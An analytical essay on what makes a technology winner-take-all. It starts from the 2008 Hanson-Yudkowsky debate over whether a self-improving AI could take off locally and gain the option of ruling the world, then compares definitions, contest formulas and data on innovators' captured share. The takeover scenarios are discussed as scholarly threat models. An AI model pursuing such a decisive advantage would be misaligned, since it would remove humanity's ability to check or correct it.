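# Winner-take-all technologies: how to define them and compare them with ordinary technologies

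## The 2008 dispute that raised the question

A winner-take-all technology is one whose gains tend to go to a single party, such as one firm, one country or one AI system. Most technologies do not work that way. Farming and electricity gave their early adopters an advantage and then spread to nearly everyone else. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about which pattern advanced AI would follow. Partway through, Hanson asked Yudkowsky to clarify what "winner-take-all" meant and to place such a technology on a continuum with familiar ones.

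Hanson teaches at George Mason University. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation in Berkeley that works on making powerful AI safe. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* describes as dealing with systematic human mistakes and ways to correct them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments, along with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself at great speed.

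### What the two disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not to arrive within a century, and both expected its impact and risk to be almost unprecedented. On 18 November, Hanson said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from almost no power to overwhelming power. He put that chance below 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

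Hanson had already described an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each generation to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that people could use computers to improve computers, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community, so a small team with a few big ideas does not get far ahead.

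Yudkowsky thought the case was too weak to count, because a better way of editing text saves a writer some time but doesn't improve the brain that thinks up the sentences. An AI that improved itself would improve the part that does the thinking.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether rapid growth would be concentrated in one place, rather than about how fast it would be. On 7 December 2008, winding up his side of the debate, Hanson named locality as the real sticking point. He also expected very fast growth, but he thought the whole world would speed up together. In a later restatement, which a critic quotes in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may come to double every few months or faster. Yudkowsky wrote four days after Hanson's 7 December post that his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two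 years instead of a week. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, mostly about a later round of the argument, between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, presents the 2008 dispute as one about speed. It says Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected something between a few hours and a few years.

### Takeoff, diffusion, lag and gap

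Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The takeoff is local if one AI does this while the others remain far behind, and global if many AIs share what they learn and advance together. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and Hanson expected a global one.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to others. Suppose two bakeries bake the same amount of bread. In March one installs an oven that doubles its output, and in September the oven diffuses when the other bakery buys the same model. The lag is the time by which the follower trails the leader, which here is six months. The gap is the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's at a given moment. It is two to one from March until September and one to one after that.

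A short lag can mean a small gap or an enormous one, depending on how fast the leader is growing, so speed still matters to the debate. On 30 November Hanson wrote that he found it hardest to believe an AI could grow so fast, doubling in an hour for example, that its whole rise took less time than one team's usual lead over another, or than its rivals would need to react. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011, they agreed that, in general, speeding up one party's progress makes a local outcome more likely if everyone else's speed stays the same.

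### The exchange of 29 and 30 November

Hanson's request grew out of a scenario in Yudkowsky's post "Total Nano Domination", published on 27 November. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has nanofactories, machines that can build things to order at the molecular scale, including extremely fast computers. Several states are racing to copy human minds onto those computers, and one gets working copies a day before its rivals. The copies run at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year to fix their own flaws. They then reach a hundred thousand times human speed, which gives them about ten years per hour, and later a million times, which gives them more than a century. Yudkowsky said he did not believe in this particular future. He wanted to show that races become less stable once a technology has taken over its own supply chain and research.

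Hanson answered on 29 November with "Total Tech Wars". He observed that a new technology usually makes the world richer but helps some people more than others and leaves a few worse off, so anyone can describe it as a conflict. Anyone can also describe a conflict as a total war, in which the other side will accept only complete victory and one's own side must therefore never cooperate with it. Someone who combines the two descriptions can present a new technology as the decisive battle between us and them. Hanson thought people were far too ready to see technology this way, and he warned that talking about it this way could itself cause such a war.

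He agreed that a technology could upset the existing order. Copying human brains onto computers was the largest disruption he could foresee, and he granted that one group might gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough when the computers cost far less than human wages. But he did not think the size of the disruption was enough to settle the question, and he argued that anyone who did not think every big technology leads to total war had to explain what made this one different.

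Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he disliked Hanson's name for the scenario, because one party can win without any fighting. He said he generally called it "winner take all" and had been planning a post under that title. He thought the technologies in question would be winner-take-all unless somebody made a special effort to prevent it.

In a further comment he sorted technologies by how steep their "landscape" is. In a smooth landscape nobody takes all, even if participants keep their discoveries secret. In a steeper one, a participant that keeps its discoveries secret can pull ahead as its gains compound, while sharing keeps the leader's portion of the progress small. In a landscape with cliffs, one more discovery can give a participant at least the option of taking over the world, however much everyone had shared until then. He thought the landscape for nanotechnology was probably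 steep and argued that the one for AI had cliffs.

That is already a rough scale with three steps, but Yudkowsky did not place any familiar technology on it, so a reader cannot tell where the steam engine or the atomic bomb, for example, would fall. Hanson challenged him on this point. He replied that calling a technology more winner-take-all than usual takes an argument, and calling it far more so than anything humans have ever seen takes a very good one.

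### The definition, and what Hanson found missing

The next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky (2008) defined a technology as winner-take-all if, other things being equal, a local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. A local entity is any one party, such as a firm, a country or an AI system.

The term "singleton" comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. People living under any of these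 might still lead very different lives.

Bostrom meant the concept of a singleton to be broader than that of a world government. A moral code that agents everywhere enforced on each other could count as one, if it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour. But a government of the entire Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach. Russell, a commenter on *Singletons Rule OK*, objected that the world already has a singleton if the term is interpreted this broadly.

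Yudkowsky deliberately described becoming a singleton as an option. A party with that option might decline it or use its position kindly. Whether the option exists depends on the technology, not on anyone's moral stance.

Hanson replied that he had wanted Yudkowsky to clarify the idea, and especially "to place it on a continuum with other familiar techs". He had suggested looking at outcome variance, or how unequal a technological change makes the competitors' results. If Yudkowsky preferred to keep "winner-take-all" for cases where somebody gets the option of ruling, he said, they would need new terms for the properties of the technology that lead to that option. Once the meaning was clear, Hanson would want arguments that AI fitted it.

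The complaint seems fair, because Yudkowsky had defined an outcome without naming its causes. Even if a technology does tend to produce that outcome, comparing it with others requires asking why. In his reply, Yudkowsky did not address the continuum. He said that he had been talking about large localised jumps in capability and that Hanson had made the leap to total war. The two then argued about what Hanson would do if he came to believe in such jumps.

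### Why the comparison needs a common scale

Yudkowsky had said earlier in the debate that the only event he would compare with self-improving AI in size was the dawn of life. Hanson compared it with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which he counted as the last three lasting jumps in growth rates, and he pointed out that the gains had been shared more widely each time. Yudkowsky could therefore call AI unprecedented while Hanson called it similar to past technologies, and each could dismiss the other's cases as irrelevant. Yudkowsky later called this sort of exchange "reference class tennis". The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a comic example, in which one player argues that AI will be slow because computers took decades of piecemeal work, and the other argues that it will be fast because nuclear bombs did not.

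Hanson had described a way to resolve this on 19 November, using hammers as an example. He argued that whether a thing resembles a hammer depends on what one wants to know. Someone packing a tool kit cares about weight and bulk, while someone decorating a wall cares about texture and colour. A scale specifies which property people are comparing. If both sides agree to measure what fraction of the gains stayed with the party that started a technology, they can place farming and the steam engine on the same scale. Calling AI "unprecedented" then means claiming that it will fall beyond every known case, and the two sides can argue about how far.

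The 2011 debate came closer to this, because its motion included a quantity and two familiar cases for comparison. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson said the main issue had to be how different this technology was from others, because people have vast experience of how far one team gets ahead of another with ordinary technologies. Yudkowsky replied that the history of technology is full of teams that got very far ahead, and Hanson answered that they did so on relatively narrow things. The audience began at 45 votes for the motion and 40 against and finished at 32 for and 33 against, with many more people undecided.

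A continuum may still be useful for a technology that seems either to let a party take over the world or not, because such a technology can have intermediate stages. Yudkowsky's own post on nanotechnology gives an example. Self-replication looks like a yes-or-no property, he wrote, but a factory might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one last expensive chip from outside. If twenty-five countries advance through those stages, sharing some results and withholding others, no country suddenly gets self-replication while the rest have nothing. The two disagreed partly about whether AI also has such stages, but with a scale they could at least have said how large a jump they had in mind.

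Doing what Hanson asked first requires a definition, because "most of the gains" and "the option of ruling" can pick out different technologies. It then requires a measure of how concentrated gains are, and some well-known technologies to calibrate it on. Those cases can also show which properties push a technology towards a single winner. How a head start becomes a gap in power, and whether that gap later closes or widens, need separate treatment. We can then restate the main arguments about AI takeoff in common terms, assess where AI stands at the end of 2026, and see how much of the original dispute a place on the scale can settle.

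## Choosing a definition

People who call a technology winner-take-all have meant at least four different things. Yudkowsky meant that one party could end up able to rule the world. Hanson wanted to discuss how unequal a technology makes its competitors' results. Economists who study pay use the phrase for markets in which a slightly better performer earns far more than the next one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, is about leads that keep growing by themselves. A technology can fit some of these descriptions and not others, so anyone comparing technologies on one scale has to choose one.

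### The option of ruling

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky defines a winner-take-all technology as one with which, "other things being equal", a local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. That condition sets aside anything people might do to prevent the outcome. Yudkowsky mentions binding agreements that the parties enforce by examining source code or by continuous monitoring. A technology can therefore be winner-take-all even if a treaty stops anyone from winning.

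Bostrom's paper on singletons gives a good reason to draw the line at the ability to rule. When one of many states stagnates or turns cruel, other states can overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and outside ideas can reach those who stay. Bostrom pointed out that none of these protections would work against a bad singleton. He also thought surveillance and mind control might let a singleton last forever. If he is right, going from 90% of the world's wealth to control over the world is a bigger change than going from 50% to 90%.

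In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used a closely related term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to permit complete world domination. A winner-take-all technology is one that tends to give some party this advantage. If the party uses it to take control, the result is a singleton, but a party can also have the advantage without using it, until somebody catches up.

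How large the lead has to be depends on the opposition. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. A country that could kill everyone, including its own people, would not have a decisive strategic advantage for that reason alone.

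The drawback of the option definition is that it puts nearly every technology in the same category. Neither the lawnmower nor the printing press gave anyone the option of ruling the world, and the definition alone doesn't tell us which came closer.

### How unequal the results become

Hanson (2008) described his preferred measure in *Friendliness Factors*, about two weeks before he asked Yudkowsky for a continuum. He imagined several firms designing their next lawnmower or mobile phone, and asked how much better the best firm's product would be than the second best, the average or the worst, relative to cost. The wider the spread, the more each firm should worry that this round of competition will be its last. Hanson then applied the idea to much larger innovations. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, which is close to the widest possible spread, while farming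 and industry produced much smaller gaps between competitors.

Outcome spread is the natural candidate for a continuum because it applies to both a lawnmower and the origin of life, and it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how much inequality counts as winning. But using it requires specifying which outcome is measured and among whom. Hanson's example begins with the quality of products, while his historical cases concern the success of competitors. These quantities can differ because a mower that is 5% better might attract 5% more customers, or nearly all of them, depending on how sensitive demand is to quality. Hanson includes this sensitivity in his list of things that affect the spread.

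How winner-take-all a technology looks also depends on whether the leader is compared with the second-best competitor or the average one. Hanson noted that adding competitors tends to shrink the leader's margin over the second best and increase its margin over the average. In a marathon with ten thousand runners, the winner may finish a few seconds ahead of the next runner and two hours ahead of the typical one. A technology that attracts many imitators could therefore look less winner-take-all by the first comparison and more so by the second.

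A wide spread also does not determine who will win. In "Total Tech Wars", the post that started the exchange over the definition, Hanson observed that extra variance hurts the chances of whoever is ahead and helps whoever is behind. A weak chess player, for example, would rather settle a match by tossing a coin. So a technology can have a wide outcome spread either because it entrenches the current leader or because it reshuffles the rankings.

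### Large rewards for small differences

Economists had been using "winner-take-all" for years before the 2008 debate. Robert Frank and Philip Cook made the phrase well known with their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society*. Their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* starts with a factory that pays by the piece, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1% more than one who assembles 100. In a winner-take-all market, by contrast, small differences in performance often lead to very large differences in reward. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1995 review of the book, identified two features of such markets: they reward relative rather than absolute performance, and most of the reward goes to a few people at the top.

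The economist Sherwin Rosen had worked out much of the mechanism in a 1981 paper, "The Economics of Superstars". Audiences do not regard two mediocre singers as a substitute for one excellent singer, and recordings let the excellent singer reach a million listeners with hardly more work than reaching a thousand. Together, these let someone who is only slightly better serve most of the market. Frank and Cook give the printing press as an earlier example, because it let a few gifted storytellers displace millions of village storytellers.

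A small difference in performance can also be worth a lot because so much money depends on the job. Frank describes a company with annual earnings of $10 billion that is choosing between two candidates for chief executive. If the better one would raise earnings by 3%, the difference is worth $300 million, so even a salary of $100 million could be a bargain.

This definition fits the worry that a tiny lead in a race could decide everything. Frank and Cook (2013), in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, say that payoffs in these markets depend more on rank order than on productivity in the traditional sense. But a party can take nearly everything without meeting that description. If one firm's product is a hundred times as good as its only rival's and earns a hundred times as much, the firm takes 99% of the money even though the reward is exactly proportional to performance. The definition also covers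 markets where the stakes for the world are small, such as opera singing.

### A lead that feeds itself

RAND defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic regime in which asymmetries widen over time and progressively limit the follower's ability to contest the leader's position. Under this definition, the direction of change matters more than the size of the lead. Suppose one country's AI income is twice another's this year, 1.8 times next year and 1.5 times the year after. The first country is well ahead but does not have a decisive economic advantage. A country whose ratio goes from 1.1 to 1.2 to 1.4 may have one, if being ahead is what widens its lead.

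A companion essay by the report's author, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, presents the idea as an economic analogue of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage and distinguishes it from simply being ahead. The model tracks gaps in income and leaves out military and geopolitical power, so a decisive economic advantage need not give its holder the option to rule. The author counted a simulated race only if the income gap reached a hundred to one and was still widening, which puts a size threshold back into the definition.

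Yudkowsky's steep landscape, in which a secretive leader extends its lead as its gains compound, is close to what RAND describes. His landscape with cliffs differs because someone can gain the option of ruling through one discovery, after a long period when no one was ahead.

The regime definition is useful early on, when the gap is still small and the follower can do something about it. However, it needs to account for how fast the gap widens. If the leader grows by 3% a year and the follower by 2%, the ratio between them grows for as long as those rates last, but few people would call that winner-take-all, because the ratio takes about seventy-one years to double.

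### The contest formula

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula in 1980 that makes some of these differences easier to see. Several rivals compete for a prize, and each puts in some amount of effort, which can stand for money, troops or the quality of a product. Raise each rival's effort *x* to a power *r*. A rival's share of the prize is its own result divided by the sum of everyone's results, its own included:

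$$\text{share}_i = \frac{x_i^{\,r}}{x_1^{\,r} + x_2^{\,r} + \dots + x_n^{\,r}}$$

The exponent *r* sets how strongly the outcome responds to a lead. Suppose two rivals make efforts of 1.1 and 1, so that the leader is 10% ahead. When *r* is 1, the leader gets 1.1 divided by 2.1, or about 52% of the prize, which is the same as its share of the effort. When *r* is 10, 1.1 to the tenth power is about 2.59, and the leader gets 2.59 divided by 3.59, or about 72%. When *r* is 50, 1.1 to the fiftieth power is about 117, and the leader gets 117 divided by 118, or about 99%.

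Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, call the exponent *r* the sensitivity parameter. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the terms "rich-rewarding" for an exponent above 1 and "poor-rewarding" for one below 1. With *r* at 0.5, a contestant who puts in four times a rival's effort gets only twice as much of the prize. As *r* grows without limit, whoever is ahead by any amount takes everything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the standard Lanchester equations of military combat correspond to this limit, because the force that is larger after adjusting for fighting effectiveness is certain to win.

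In this formula, the leader's share also depends on the number of rivals. With *r* at 10 and a 10% lead, the leader gets 72% against one rival but only about 21% against ten equal rivals. The lead gives the same advantage over each rival in both cases, since the leader gets 2.6 times as much as any one of them, but judging by the leader's share alone would make the second contest seem much less winner-take-all.

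Tullock's formula depends on the ratio between efforts, so a 10% lead counts for the same whether the rivals are tiny or enormous. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative for two rivals in which the outcome depends on the difference between them:

$$\text{share}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(x_2 - x_1)}}$$

Here *k* has the same role as *r*. With *k* at 0.04, a side with an effort of 110 gets about 60% against a side with 100. If both efforts grow tenfold, to 1,100 and 1,000, the leader gets about 98%. So a technology could become more winner-take-all as it grows, even if the leader's percentage lead stays the same.

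The two formulas also treat a defeated side differently. Under the ratio formula, a side that puts in nothing loses everything to any rival that puts in something. Under the difference formula, with *k* still at 0.04, it keeps about 2% against an effort of 100. Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to suit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference formula to suit fighting with refuges, poor information and a tired winner. In his example of the difference formula, one side values the prize four times as highly as the other, and the side with less at stake gives up without putting in any effort and keeps 6.7%. This formula makes it easier to model Yudkowsky's remark that a party can win without any fighting.

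The choice of formula depends partly on what one thinks the contest is like. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, sort the known derivations of such formulas into four kinds, including some that start from random events and some that start from axioms. Economists use the formulas for subjects as different as sport and armed conflict. Nobody has measured *r* for technology in general, so the numbers here only illustrate a distinction.

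### Sensitivity and concentration are different things

So far the formula has given each side's share of a prize, but Hirshleifer notes that it can also give each side's probability of winning the whole prize. With efforts of 1.1 and 1 and an exponent of 1, two firms might split a market 52 to 48. Or they might enter a lottery in which the first has a 52% chance of winning the whole market and the second has a 48% chance. The lottery is winner-take-all even though the firm that makes more effort is only slightly more likely to win.

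Papers differ on whether Tullock's formula describes a winner-take-all contest. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) says it does when the exponent is 1, because each number the formula produces is a player's probability of winning. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) treats each number as the fraction of a prize that a player receives, and reserves "winner-take-all" for the rule that whoever commits more gets everything.

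People also behave differently under the two arrangements. Cason and colleagues had pairs of players compete for 100 units of experimental money under three rules: the better performer took the whole prize, a lottery gave each player a chance of winning it in proportion to performance, or the players divided it in proportion to performance. Each player's performance also depended on a random factor. When this factor varied little, the theory predicted an effort of 70.7 when the better performer took everything and 34.6 under the other two rules. Players did put in the most effort when the better performer took everything. They also put in more effort in the lottery than when they divided the prize, although risk-neutral players should have treated the two alike. Their payoffs in the lottery were lower and more unequal than when they divided the prize.

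A contest can also be very sensitive to a lead and still divide the money almost evenly. In a race where first prize is $55 and second prize is $45, a lead of a hundredth of a second decides who wins, but the winner gets only $10 more than the loser. A claim that a technology is winner-take-all therefore needs one number for sensitivity (how much a lead affects the outcome) and another for concentration (how unevenly the outcome divides the gains). The rank definition mostly concerns sensitivity, and outcome spread mostly concerns concentration.

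The formula can also represent a self-feeding lead if the rivals compete repeatedly. Suppose each rival's effort in the next round is proportional to what it won in the last. With an exponent of 1, a lead of 1.1 to 1 stays the same. With an exponent of 2, the ratio squares every round, and after five rounds the leader wins about 21 times as much as its rival. With an exponent below 1, the lead shrinks towards equality. The regime definition and the sensitivity agree here, because any exponent above 1 makes a lead grow. They no longer agree once winners spend their gains on something else or rivals copy them between rounds.

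Neither formula specifies the prize, which could be the lawnmower market or control of the planet. The option definition therefore also requires a fact about the prize that can't be derived from *r*.

### Four cases that separate the definitions

The table applies the definitions to four imaginary cases.

| Case | Option of ruling | Outcome spread | Reward by rank | Self-feeding lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
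| One firm sells nearly all lawnmowers | No | Wide among mower makers, tiny across the world | Only if its mowers are just slightly better | Only if its lead makes itself grow |
| A slight leader has a first strike that nobody can answer | Yes | Narrow until it strikes | Yes, if control counts as a reward | Not necessarily |
| A leader could take over and declines | Yes | Can stay narrow | Not in the results | Not if it shares what it has |
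| All countries form a federation | Not for any one country | Can be narrow | No | No |

The lawnmower firm shows why a large share is not enough. It may have 95% of sales while every other industry and every government carries on as before. Hanson's measure gives a sensible answer if someone has specified the competitors. The spread is enormous among lawnmower makers, but among all the firms in the world, the mower firm is just one of many modest successes. The rank and regime columns depend on history that market share doesn't reveal, since the firm may have earned its position with a far better machine and may now be slowly losing it.

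In the first-strike case, two countries have equal economies and nearly equal arsenals, but one has just learned to find all of the other's missiles. We assume that it could destroy those missiles without retaliation, and that no third country could resist it afterwards. Almost any ordinary measure, including income, would show the two countries as level, even though one of them could choose to rule the others. If the rival could hide its missiles again within a month, the leader would have had a decisive strategic advantage without ever having a lead that reinforced itself.

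A leader may be able to use a technology to take over but choose not to. Yudkowsky designed his option definition so that this restraint would not change whether the technology counts as winner-take-all. Outcome spread is measured after the event, so the same restraint makes the technology look less winner-take-all. The option definition is therefore better in principle, but it is much harder to apply because an unused option does not appear in records of who owned what. A historian would have to work out what the leader could have done, which can be guesswork even with good archives.

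Whether a world federation counts as a winner depends on the word "local" in the definition. Yudkowsky counted a federated world government with its own military as a kind of singleton, and he also imagined a galactic operating system controlled by an 80% majority. But if all countries set up a world government together, no single country has won. A technology such as reliable lie detection might make world government more likely without being winner-take-all, because it would help everyone trust a treaty. Bostrom listed lie detection among the technologies that could help a singleton form, and cryptography among those that could hinder some kinds. He also suggested that a singleton formed before a breakthrough might share its benefits more fairly than a state or group that got there first.

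An alliance counts as a local entity, so an alliance of three countries that imposed its rule on the rest of the world would clearly be a winner. It is less clear whether an alliance of 150 countries that did the same to the remaining few dozen would be one too. Anyone who uses the option definition has to state how much of the world the winning side can include before its victory no longer counts as local.

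### Putting a threshold on a continuum

There are two ways to turn the option definition, which looks like a yes-or-no test, into a scale. One is to estimate the probability that somebody crosses the threshold. Yudkowsky's phrase "tends to" already implies a probability. If the race to develop a technology were run a hundred times from the same starting point, its score would be the number of runs in which one party ended up able to rule. A better lawnmower would score zero, while some other technology might score 5 or 60. Hanson was comparing views on roughly this scale when he put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

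The alternative is to ask how large a lead a party needs to cross the threshold. Suppose that a party can rule once it holds 90% of some resource, and that it has one rival. Under the contest formula, it needs nine times its rival's effort if the exponent is 1, a lead of about 25% if the exponent is 10, and a lead of about 4.5% if the exponent is 50. The lead can also be measured in time. In Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, a lead of one day was enough, whereas a firm that launches a new lawnmower a day before its competitors gains almost nothing. Either figure holds only for particular rivals with particular defences, as the example of the technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 shows.

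These two scales can rank the same technologies in opposite orders. Suppose a 5% lead in one technology would be enough to rule, but everyone publishes their results immediately and no lead ever exceeds 1%. Another technology requires a tenfold lead, but the work is secret and progress is so fast that tenfold leads are common. The first technology is safer in practice, even though it requires a smaller lead. The chance that somebody gets the option depends on both the lead required and the leads that actually occur, so an argument about that chance needs both figures.

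### Matching the definition to the question

A government deciding whether it needs a treaty before a technology arrives should use the option definition. It needs to know whether anyone could take control, and it can't tell that from the winner's good intentions or present income. The regime definition is more useful for a follower deciding whether to act this year or wait, because a small but growing lead may be more dangerous to it than a large but shrinking one.

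The rank definition suits questions about how people will compete. If a small lead brings an enormous reward, rivals have a reason to spend heavily on getting slightly ahead. Frank and Cook argue that this is why markets organised like tournaments attract a wastefully large share of resources. A laboratory could race in this way for a prize far short of world domination, or for one that is smaller than the laboratory believes.

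Outcome spread is the most workable definition for Hanson's original request, a comparison between AI and familiar technologies. Historical records show who gained from steam engines or electricity much more often than they show what a leader could have done but didn't. Outcome spread also distinguishes those technologies from one another, whereas the option definition would put them all at or near zero. The weakness of outcome spread is the first-strike case, in which two parties look equal until one of them rules. The comparison therefore also needs an estimate of the chance that some party gets the option of ruling.

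## Measuring how far the gains concentrate

Any figure for how far a technology's gains concentrate depends on who counts as a possible winner, what counts as a gain and what period is measured. An example later in this section shows that different choices can give figures of 3% and 48% for the same technology, with no mistake in either.

### Winner, prize and period

The winners could be firms, countries or alliances. Suppose an American firm invents a better way to make glass and two other American firms copy it. Over ten years the method earns the three firms 100 units of profit. The inventor earns 40, of which 25 come from home and 15 from a subsidiary in Germany, and the copiers earn 30 each at home. If we count by firm, the leader has 40%. If we count by the owners' country, the United States has 100%. If we count by where the factories are, the United States has 85% and Germany has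 15%, so an alliance of the two has 100%.

Firms often move technology abroad in this way. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that about 75% of the technologies that American firms passed to subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, up from about 27% in the 1960s. These technologies quickly reached other countries but stayed within the same firm, so only a count by country would show them spreading.

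The prize could be profit, income, military power or control. Profit is the easiest to find in company accounts, but it leaves out what buyers save and what workers earn. A country's income includes those gains but is a poor measure of military power or control, as the first-strike case showed. Even within business, money can be a poor guide to output. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that revenue per employee at AI firms reflects how much value they capture rather than a clear increase in what they produce. For example, a firm that doubles its prices and keeps its customers doubles its revenue per employee without producing more.

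The length of the period matters because early leads often fade. If an inventor has all the sales for three years and 20% for the next seventeen, its share over the full twenty years is 32%, assuming steady total sales. The starting date matters too. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) dates the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and estimates that countries adopted it 37 years later on average. Its data on electric cars begin in 2010, exactly 37 years after the prototype. Electric cars were already on sale in the 1890s, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century.

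### How much the innovator keeps

The most direct measure is the captured share, the fraction of a technology's total gains that its originator keeps:

$$\text{captured share} = \frac{\text{innovator's profit}}{\text{innovator's profit} + \text{rivals' profits} + \text{users' savings}}$$

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2% of the gains from technological progress between 1948 and 2001. He based this on Schumpeterian profits, which are the profits firms make because they can keep some of the returns from innovating. Suppose a chair costs $50 to make and sells for $50, and a new process cuts the cost to $40. The maker could keep the whole $10 by leaving the price unchanged, but competition can force the price down. If the maker captures 2%, the price falls to $40.20, so buyers save $9.80 and the maker keeps 20 cents. In *Schumpeterian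 Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators captured only a tiny fraction of the gains.

This is the best single number for ordinary technologies, but it is an average over a whole economy. It doesn't show how innovators divided the 2% among themselves, and one firm could have taken half of it. Profits also leave out founders' and engineers' pay. And a firm that captured only 2% of a $10 trillion gain would still have $200 billion, which might make it far richer than any rival even though nearly all the benefit went to other people.

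Economists have also compared the private return to research, which goes to the firm that pays for it, with the social return, which goes to everyone including that firm. Mansfield and several co-workers compared the two for seventeen industrial innovations. They estimated the resources each innovation saved and the value of the extra output it made possible, then adjusted for factors such as displaced products and research that never reached the market. The median private return was 25% a year and the median social return was 56%. The US National Science Foundation commissioned two later studies of twenty innovations each. One found a median private return of 36% and a median social return of 70%, and the other found 24% and 99%.

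Studies of single innovations can miss benefits that turn up in unrelated firms. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses data on many American firms over time to look for these benefits. When one firm does research, others working on similar technology may learn from it, while those selling competing products may lose customers. The paper measures the two effects separately, because firms that use similar technology can make different products and so may not be competitors.

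They also had to account for the possibility that firms do more research and perform better just because their field has become promising. To isolate the effect of research, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much firms spend on it for reasons unrelated to how promising the field is. Firms gained more by learning from other firms' research than they lost in business to those firms, and the social return was at least twice the private return. Smaller firms produced lower social returns because they worked more in technological niches.

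*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. Another version of the paper, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, also puts the ratio at about 4. By that estimate, a firm gets about a quarter of the return on each extra dollar it spends on research.

A quarter is far more than 2%, and Mansfield's medians suggest nearly a half. One reason for the difference is that Nordhaus's total covers productivity growth in general, including improvements from public research or from workers learning on the job, which no innovator could charge for. Mansfield's total covers only the gains from seventeen projects that firms chose to fund.

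A rate of return also gives little weight to distant benefits. At 56% a year, a saving ten years from now counts about one eighty-fifth as much as the same saving today. If an innovator's profits come early and users go on saving for decades, comparing the two rates makes the innovator's part of the gain look larger than it is. The captured share therefore better shows who ended up with the gains, while the two returns are more useful for explaining why a firm did the research at all.

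### How soon rivals learn, copy and enter

Innovators keep so little partly because their knowledge leaks to rivals. Mansfield (1985) asked 100 American firms how quickly this happens. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within twelve to eighteen months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year.

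*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace the same flow, and estimates the usual lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, but a citation appears only after somebody has done further work with the idea and written it up. Mansfield's figures depend on firms' judgement of what their rivals knew, so neither method dates a leak exactly.

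A rival that knows how a product works also needs time and money to make its own version. In an earlier study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, Mansfield and co-workers found that imitators on average spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. Suppose a firm takes five years to develop a product, and a rival learns the details a year after the launch. If the rival takes 70% as long to develop its version, it reaches the market four and a half years after the innovator. It could arrive earlier if it learned of the project and started work before the launch.

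Imitation costs varied widely between products. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator. In these cases, the innovator often had practical experience with related products, which was not recorded in any patent.

Patents slowed imitators less than one might expect. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, because without a patent a rival could often work out a drug's composition cheaply. The firms thought a patent had kept the first imitator away for four years or more for about 15% of the innovations.

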